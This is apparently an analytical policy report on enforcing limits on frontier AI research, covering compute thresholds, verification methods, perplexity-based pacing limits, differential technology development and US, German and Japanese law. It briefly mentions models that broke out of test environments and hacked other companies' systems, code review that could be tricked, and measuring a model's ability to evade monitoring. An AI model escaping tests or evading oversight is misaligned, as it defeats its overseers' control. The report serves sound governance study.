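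*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for most treaty plans that rely on checking computing power. A reply noted that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have taken more. The draft treaty's cap is also a hundred times lower than 10^26, so a run anywhere near 10^26 would still break it. The disclosure is a bigger problem for laws that start at 10^26, and for the belief that counting operations tells a regulator how capable a model is.

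AI research needs far less equipment than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small in the world. Australia's 1946 warning about judging research by the size of its installations therefore already applies to AI.

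Researchers also have to test their ideas at large scale, because many that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some do well only in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A hidden laboratory with a few chips would see only the smaller gain and might drop the idea. It would eventually need a large cluster to learn which ideas matter, and large clusters are easy to detect.

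### Twenty-eight ways to check

Article IX of the draft would require each government to assign a domestic agency to keep in touch with AI researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked in restricted fields, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This resembles the Allied staff registers, and the number of people to monitor is manageable. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

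In June 2026 Scher listed 28 methods that governments could use to check such a ban, without taking a position on what it should cover. He considered three kinds of violator: secret state programmes, established companies that mostly obey the law, and determined academics with little money. The table pairs six of the methods with their closest postwar counterparts.

| Method | How it would work | Postwar counterpart | Main weakness |
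|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | Governments offer rewards, anonymity and perhaps asylum | None on any scale | It needs an insider willing to talk |
| Interviews | Inspectors question researchers and officials | Allied teams questioned laboratory staff | People can lie, and lie detectors are unreliable |
| Registered plans | Companies submit research plans before starting | The Japanese reporting form listed planned projects | Nobody can predict well what research will lead to |
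| Resident auditors | Inspectors work full time inside companies | Occasional visits to laboratories | Companies would find them intrusive |
| Automated code review | An AI system screens all of a company's code | None | Someone may hide code from it or trick it |
| Review of training runs | Inspectors look for unfamiliar algorithms in large runs | Control of large installations | It misses undeclared data centres |

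Reviewing training runs is the cleverest of these because it exploits the need for many chips. A secret laboratory could develop an algorithm on a few hidden chips, but inspectors would see the unpublished method as soon as the laboratory used it in a monitored data centre. Scher also rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work highly. American financial regulators already pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties they collect, and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

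Undeclared data centres are the most serious weakness, since a government that owned one could both test algorithms and train models there. A treaty could give inspectors a right to search at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Its inspectors can search any site in a member country without that country's consent, but no member has ever invoked this right. The Western European Union's inspectors had a weaker power to check without warning, and France blocked its use in private factories.

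The burden would fall mainly on researchers. Some of the methods would put monitoring software on their computers or confine them to secure buildings without their phones. Scher warns that governments could use these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that inspections could leak company secrets. Governments could start interviews and whistleblower schemes at once, but most of the checks on what chips are doing still need years of development.

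Scher informally guesses that making the research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level. A large fall is plausible because most researchers want to work legally and investors would leave quickly. The apparent lack of secret rocket projects in occupied Germany only weakly supports this guess, because nobody there could have paid for one.

### When AI does the research

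Staff registers, interviews and prison sentences are designed for human researchers, who are doing less of the work. Scher wrote in his June paper that the leading companies were trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, though people were still important in the process. He expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, is easy to copy and much harder to detect than a human researcher, especially if it is small enough to run on consumer hardware.

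The draft treaty allows people to keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, judged that models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much of the research towards superintelligence. That was reasonable then, but if a treaty with the same exemption took effect now, people could legally keep using some models that are capable of assisting research. Developing a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a few chips can run it afterwards. A group that could not hire a hundred specialists might instead run a hundred copies of a model.

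How much this matters depends on whether research is short of ideas or short of experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI had caused 80 per cent of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because the company would also have given its researchers more computing power. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

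(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If a treaty cut research computing to a tenth, progress would fall to 10^(−0.45), or about 35 per cent of its former pace. If AI agents also supplied ten times as much labour, progress would be 10^(0.55) × 10^(−0.45) = 1.26 times as fast as before the treaty. The agents need chips, so a strict limit on chips would also limit them. The exponents are rough guesses, but the calculation shows why Tadepalli favours regulating the computing power used for research as well as the size of training runs.

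Nobody can reliably undo the creation of such a model either. When the American army dumped Japan's cyclotrons in the sea, it knew they were gone. But a leading open model's files take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and training produces many copies along the way. Barnett says that proving to another government that every copy is gone is an unsolved problem. He lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. Three of the five are the creation, release and autonomous spread of a catastrophically dangerous model, which for him includes one that could substantially speed up AI research. The other two are continued algorithmic progress and new approaches that need much less computing power.

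Barnett recommends acting before anyone knows exactly where the point of no return is. Governments could start by tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and requiring companies to report their models' abilities. None of these steps would stop AI research, so the burden of taking them now is relatively small. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes similar reporting, covering how much of a company's research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

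Scher suggests preventing the problem by limiting what models learn. A treaty might cap computer code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and forbid models that score above a set level on tests of AI research. For existing models, he suggests restricting chips to approved ones, though he notes that similar locks on films and music have a poor record. Monitoring AI agents closely would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

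### The dispute over a yardstick

A ban on research that would "significantly increase" capabilities needs some way of measuring them. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He published the company's scores on a measure of how well a model predicts text, and called for developers to agree on shared limits based on this and other measurements. They would commit to not crossing a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated goal. The limits would be a voluntary industry standard, not a legal requirement.

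A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it assigns a probability p to the one that actually comes next. Over N tokens, its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and lower is better. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as models enter the range between 0.70 and 0.68. If he uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at 0.70 gives the correct token a typical probability of e^(−0.70), or 49.7 per cent, and one at 0.68 gives it 50.7 per cent.

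Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of just 0.02 took nearly eleven months at the old rate but takes under seven weeks at the new one. Governments would struggle to negotiate successive limits that fast.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own scores, but saw three drawbacks in using the measure as a limit. One is that it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach it to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a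 Chinese report on the reply, his examples were two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a better text-prediction score than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability, so a limit on text prediction would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan's second objection was that a developer could change its training so that the score got worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, using the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Kaplan's third objection was that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models aims their developers did not intend. He would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

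Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total −ln p of 1.4, a model that treats the word as one token scores 1.4 per token, while a model that splits it in two averages 0.7. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to any limit than equally good models from OpenAI, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to be wary of the measure. Regulators could remove this particular bias by scoring models per character of a shared text.

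Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence on how much a limit would slow AI. Among downloadable models with equal text-prediction scores, ability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent of the frontier rate. If the same is true of the leading companies, a cap on those scores would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over to them, and companies would respond to a cap by putting more effort into whatever it left out.

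Like the Allies' 1951 limits on radio valves, a limit on how well a model can predict text would need constant revision, but regulators wouldn't have to guess anyone's intentions. It would be easier to get round than the valve limits, because a valve's frequency is close to what makes it useful in a radar set, whereas a model's text-prediction score is only one influence on its abilities. Larsen and colleagues think a limit would do some good as part of a wider set of limits, and that seems the most it could do.

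### Could such a ban work?

Few people have the skills to advance the frontier of AI, and few companies make the equipment. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The Allies had no comparable point of control over chemistry in 1945. A ban could also succeed without stopping every violation if it made the work illegal, poorly paid and hard to test at scale.

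Critics reply that the nuclear model behind such plans does not fit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, lists the usual differences: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, and private companies lead its development. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly for showing which approaches to rule out. The review gives the example of secrecy, since Soviet spies obtained ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its security. An algorithm is smaller and easier to steal than a bomb design.

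Governments that refuse to open military data centres or secret research programmes to inspectors also could not reassure their rivals that they were obeying the treaty, even if they were. Barnett points to the nuclear arms treaties in which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections despite deep mistrust. But those inspectors were counting missiles, which are easier to recognise than a forbidden experiment on a permitted chip.

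If an imperfect ban cut both research labour and research computing to a tenth, the upper end of Scher's guess, progress would also fall to a tenth of its former pace by Tadepalli's formula. A dangerous model that would have come within reach of 16 unmonitored chips in 4.2 years would then take about 42 years, or about 11 if algorithms had been improving sixtyfold a year before the ban. Either delay would give safety researchers valuable time. But this rough calculation holds only while hidden laboratories depend on human researchers. If they could run capable AI agents, their supply of labour would depend on how many chips they had hidden.

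## Whether lasting legal limits could change which AI capabilities come first

A delay to dangerous AI helps only if people use the extra time to prepare, above all by finishing protective technologies first. The theory behind this strategy, differential progress, began with doubts about whether bans work at all.

### The theory and its sources

In *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of dangers that could end humanity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He also thought it would be exceedingly hard to prevent every violation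 of a ban unless the technology needed rare materials or large factories. Imperfect enforcement is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violations do little damage, but a single violation could be fatal if it released a machine that copies itself in the wild.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned this into advice for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development*. They distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing. Safety technologies, such as code locks on nuclear warheads, change the dangerous thing itself. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from it without changing it. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal. The approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that both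 are sometimes possible. They became more modest about the idea over time, calling it a principle in an earlier version of the paper and a consideration in the revised one.

Encryption is a good example of the right order. In *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter that builds on the same work, Sandberg notes that cryptographers are designing codes to resist quantum computers before anyone has one powerful enough to break today's codes. Their work has already proved useful against another threat. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to encryption after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in some current encryption, which they had found while testing new models. The companies said that the newer quantum-resistant standards were not affected.

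### Can anyone separate dangerous work from protective work?

The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that the parts of technology were so intertwined that only stopping all progress would hold back the harmful ones, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He thought attempts to separate secret military science from open science had worked only briefly, "lasting perhaps half a decade". He meant this as an objection to selective limits, but half a decade could be long enough to change which of two technologies comes first.

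People also disagree about what counts as protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a shield against nuclear missiles, which looks defensive but might make a country more willing to strike first. Bostrom, who proposed differential progress, included surveillance and superintelligence in his 2002 list of protective technologies. Many people see surveillance as a tool of tyranny, and today's ban proposals would stop superintelligence. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, such as self-copying machines. Nielsen replies that it would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

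The effects of research are hard to predict, even for people whose job is to predict them. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that Soviet officials saw no military value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used a translation to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as it did with the energy of a nuclear reaction, or when the technology improves in small steps. Language models partly fit the second case, since people could foresee that better ones would write better scams. It is much harder to predict whether a particular training method will help defenders more than attackers.

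Nielsen recommends having independent evaluators reassess each line of work at regular intervals. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) supports this approach with an economic model in which a regulator limits how fast people scale up a technology while learning whether it is harmful. Going slowly also leaves time to reduce the harm, which is harder once the technology is widely used. In the model, the best limit adapts to what the regulator has learned, and it is the only kind the regulator would still want to keep later. By this reasoning, a limit fixed in advance for decades would work poorly.

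### How much a leaky ban slows the world

A simple calculation shows what matters most. Suppose a country does a share s of the world's work in a dangerous field. It bans that work and stops a fraction c of it, and a fraction d of the stopped work resumes elsewhere. The world then progresses at this fraction of its former speed:

rate = 1 − s·c·(1 − d)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that s = 0.3, c = 0.8 and d = 0.25. The ban then stops 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the world's work. A quarter of that resumes abroad, so the world loses 0.18 of its work and progresses at 0.82 of its former speed. A capability that was five years away now takes 5/0.82, or about 6.1 years.

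Rivals may also react. If the rest of the world changes its pace by a fraction g, the rate changes by (1 − s)·g.

| Change to the example | World rate | Time for a five-year path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 6.1 years |
| No work resumes elsewhere | 0.76 | 6.6 years |
| All of the stopped work resumes elsewhere | 1.00 | 5.0 years |
| Rivals speed up by 10% | 0.89 | 5.6 years |
| Rivals speed up by 30% | 1.03 | 4.9 years |
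| Rivals slow down by 10% | 0.75 | 6.7 years |
| Countries with 80% of the work join the ban | 0.52 | 9.6 years |

If rivals speed up by about 26 per cent, they cancel the ban's delay, and if they speed up more, the dangerous capability arrives sooner than it would have without a ban. But a ban might also slow them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect American limits to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. The rough shares for German aeronautical specialists suggest that about 46 per cent went to work for the occupying powers after the war. Using that figure for d gives 5.7 years. Adding more countries makes by far the biggest change in the table.

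The formula assumes that all countries contribute to one pool of knowledge. If leading developers keep their methods secret, stopping the leader delays a capability only until the next developer catches up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between America and China without global enforcement would probably give a couple of years. AI companies publish much less than they used to, so these estimates are probably a better guide than the formula to the effect of a ban by one country.

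Neither calculation includes protective research. Suppose that protective research employs a tenth as many people as the dangerous field and would finish in eight years. Without a ban, the dangerous capability arrives after five years, three years before the protection. With the ban, it arrives after 6.1 years, still 1.9 years before the protection if nobody changes fields.

If half of the people who lost their work and did not resume it abroad move to protective research, they add 0.09 to a field of 0.10. The field becomes 1.9 times as large and finishes in 8/1.9, or 4.2 years, well before the danger. Even if only about 18 per cent of them moved, the protection would arrive just in time. This is the most encouraging result in the example, and it comes entirely from the small size of the protective field. It is also optimistic, because it assumes newcomers are as good as specialists. If the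 people moved but their computing power did not, the protection would take 5.6 years under Tadepalli's formula for research progress, arriving only half a year before the danger.

A limit that slowed both fields by the same 18 per cent would do harm, because the danger would arrive after 6.1 years and the protection after 9.8, widening the gap from 3 years to 3.7. It could still help if the protection came from something other than research, such as new laws or better-defended power grids, which take years to put in place however fast AI improves.

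Researchers displaced by a ban can't be counted on to move to protective work by themselves. Japan's aircraft engineers went to railways and car companies because those were hiring. A government that bans AI research and wants more work on safety would have to pay for the new jobs. Sandberg thinks funding is politically easier than restriction because it wins supporters rather than creating opponents. It also doesn't require countries to agree, since one willing funder can start a protective project, while a ban can fail if one country refuses to join.

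### Five places to write a limit

| Where the limit is written | Who can change it | AI example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | In the United States, two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states | Free-speech and academic-freedom clauses, which mostly protect research |
| Treaty | The member states, under the treaty's own rules | The draft treaty against superintelligence, which no government has adopted |
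| Statute | A legislature, usually by simple majority | California's frontier AI law, in force; the federal SAFE AI Act, in draft |
| Funding rule | The funder, or the legislature that controls its budget | Horizon Europe's rule that the research it funds must focus on civil applications |
| Company charter | The board and shareholders, sometimes under a state attorney general's supervision | OpenAI's Charter; Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |

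AI moves so fast that a limit on it would need frequent changes, which are hard to make to a charter-level restriction. The Paris protocols of 1954 handled a similar problem by allowing a two-thirds vote to change the less important limits. Scher and colleagues take a similar approach in their proposed treaty, deliberately requiring only a small number of governments to agree to a change. The treaty's Executive Council would at first include only the United States and China.

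Funding rules are the easiest limits to write and to get round. Sandberg describes a 1996 American rule that barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private funders carried on, and several states paid for the work so that it would not move abroad. Companies pay for most of the leading AI research themselves, so a rule about public money would mainly affect universities.

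### Free speech and secret research in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts treat much scientific writing as speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two policies. One would require companies to get government approval before training or releasing a powerful model. The other would classify AI research, making it a crime to publish, as is already the case with nuclear weapons research.

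They think classification would face the harder test. A government order that stops someone from publishing is a prior restraint, and courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test from that case requires the government to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

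A court has applied the test to secret science and sided with the government only once, in 1979, when a federal judge stopped The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article that claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter with much of the same information, so no higher court ruled on the question. In September 2025, Mark and Scher doubted that speculative risks from AI would meet the test, because the government could point to what a hydrogen bomb does but had no comparable evidence about AI. More evidence has appeared since then, and legislators now refer to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. But a judge would still have to decide whether a particular algorithm would cause irreparable damage, which remains very hard to show.

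In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The courts treated source code, which people can read, as speech, but distinguished it from code that only machines can read. The case never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher infer from this and later rulings that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces.

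If they are right, American law protects the research that a lasting ban would most need to cover. The government could control large training runs and the release of weights, but researchers could keep publishing better algorithms.

Approval rules have a better chance in court. Courts allow a licensing system that touches on speech if it has clear standards, quick decisions and review by a judge, and the government must justify each refusal. In 2010 the Supreme Court also let the government bar a group from training designated terrorist organisations in conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think a government could use that ruling to defend limits on models that help people make biological weapons. They see slow government agencies as a practical obstacle. Agencies also need new authority from Congress to impose rules this broad.

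### Research freedom in Germany and Japan

Article 5 of Germany's Basic Law protects the freedom of research and teaching. Parliament has no general power to restrict them, so any limit must protect something else of constitutional rank, such as life or human dignity. Even so, creating a human embryo for research has been a crime in Germany since 1991. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a strict law on genetic engineering, partly because scientists did not yet know the technology's long-term effects. A German government could therefore defend a ban on dangerous AI research before anyone had proved the danger, which an American government would struggle to do.

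Article 23 of Japan's constitution guarantees academic freedom in one short sentence, but parliament has still restricted research. Under a law passed in 2000, implanting a cloned human embryo carries up to ten years in prison. Germany and Japan therefore both have criminal bans on certain experiments under constitutions written during the postwar occupations. Embryo research is a small field with few customers, though, and these laws define the forbidden act precisely.

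Neither Germany nor Japan currently restricts AI research in this way. The European Union's AI Act, which applies in Germany, exempts systems developed only for scientific research. Japan's AI law of 2025 promotes research and contains no penalties.

### The American bills

California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not limit research or capabilities. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect how California implements the law to influence AI policy well beyond the state.

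In September 2026, one senator wanted a bill to shut down dangerous AI, another wanted a safety bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, but senators said none of these was moving, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). By early December, Congress had three more detailed proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models and would let states adopt stronger laws.

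The proposals differ in how much they would control. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Two Democrats and a Republican published its outline on 19 November. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as a minimum that states could build on, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model.

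The draft of the SAFE AI Act also contains the clause that comes closest to differential progress. It would let the government's AI testing centre require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. The centre could also set minimum levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Unlike Law No. 25, which named forbidden subjects, this clause would limit speed and let officials set and revise the limit, much as *Technology Speed Limits* recommends.

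A limit on speed alone would not change the order in which capabilities arrive. Companies use the same general models to find weaknesses in software and to repair them, so a limit on general ability would slow both, as in the example where the gap grew. To change the order, the centre would need to set different limits for different abilities or exempt safety work, and it is unclear from the published clause whether it would.

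The delay before the bill takes effect may matter more. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most measures would start only after 18 months. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall about fivefold over those 18 months.

AI companies are also helping to write the rules, an influence IG Farben did not have over Law No. 25. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In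 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, set out his own principles for legislation and the steps the company was taking voluntarily.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk. Axios reported in September 2026 that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account included a statement that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury Secretary said humans would always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, neither government put that in a written statement.

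West Germany's 1954 promise had a text, a list of weapons, an inspectorate and a voting procedure. The American and Chinese statements have none of these, so a government could drop them without anyone being able to name the commitment it had broken. But a channel for reporting incidents could lead to further commitments, since governments that share reports learn what the other side worries about.

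### Company charters and how companies have changed them

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building highly autonomous AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. The Charter gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance of success within two years. No outsider can enforce the promise, and OpenAI itself judges whether a rival qualifies.

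OpenAI's legal structure has changed far more than its stated ideals. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, with any excess going to the non-profit. In October 2025 it removed that cap and became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged the change, and they got conditions in return for not doing so. One condition is that a safety committee under the non-profit can halt the release of a model. This is probably the firmest limit in OpenAI's structure, because it is part of an agreement with officials outside the company.

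Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the company's directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic committed to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It had revised the policy four times by February 2026, when it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

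Both companies thus gave up unconditional limits because others might go ahead regardless, a problem Bostrom raised about national laws in 2002. German universities dropped civil clauses when the political mood changed, while the companies responded to competition, but both could rewrite the rules that bound them.

### How well the postwar comparison holds

Nobody can impose a research ban on the United States or China as the Allies did on Germany, so the Allies' attempt to limit their own research is more instructive. In 1946, the same year the occupiers easily agreed to limit German research through Law No. 25, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux, one of the scholars whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American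 dominance. He thinks the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers could destroy each other.

The limits that West Germany accepted in 1954 are a better precedent, because its government got sovereignty and American protection in return. Nobody could offer the United States or China comparable protection for giving up advanced AI. But smaller countries such as Britain, Japan or Germany might accept limits on their own research in exchange for security and access to the leading models, and Scher and colleagues propose offering countries that sort of benefit. The comparison therefore supports limits on America's allies much better than limits on America.

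Commercial demand would make AI harder to limit than German rocketry was. Only a government would have paid for forbidden rocket work, whereas more than a billion people use AI and investors expect large returns. But companies need banks, landlords and customers, and they can't easily hide from the law. Sandberg concludes from past cases that bans affect research and commercial development more than the technology itself, because researchers mostly work in the open for organisations that try to obey the law. Many AI researchers also want limits, while no comparable group of German rocket engineers seems to have asked for Law No. 25. In the summer of 2026 over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

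The governments that banned German rocket research also competed to hire the people who did it, and something similar could happen with AI. If the United States banned some AI research and China did not, researchers could move to China or to a third country that wanted an AI industry. China would be an obvious choice for Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories. Barnett notes that a few governments willing to take in these researchers could undermine a system that relies on interviewing researchers.

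### The strongest case for a limit, and the strongest case against

Sandberg's review of past bans contains the strongest evidence for both sides. Bans have worked when the technology needed large, visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when one authority made the decisions. They have failed against small and portable technologies, strong incentives and many independent decision-makers.

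Supporters of legal limits can point out that leading AI still needs enormous data centres and that two countries do most of the work on it. A ban can be temporary and imperfect, as long as it holds back the danger until the protection is ready. So few people work on protection that a modest number of newcomers could have it ready years sooner. Nielsen compares a ban to a front-door lock, which is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He also thinks public opposition has delayed some kinds of nuclear technology for decades by making them expensive, without a ban.

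Opponents can answer that AI also depends on algorithms, which are about as portable as a technology can be. Sandberg reports that American controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed for that reason. He thinks AI is so desirable that finding ways to make it safe is more plausible than restricting it. A ban by one country might also give the lead to a less careful one. Even those who drafted the treaty accept that it would give up useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian government.

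Both sides could agree on most of this and still disagree about whether safety research can advance without more capable models. If researchers can learn a lot more from existing models, a ban gives them time to do so, and displaced researchers have useful work to move to. But a ban also slows safety research if researchers need each new generation of models in order to study its dangers. Much safety research today studies existing models, which are poorly understood, so safety researchers would probably have enough work during a pause of a year or two. It is less clear that they would during a pause lasting decades.
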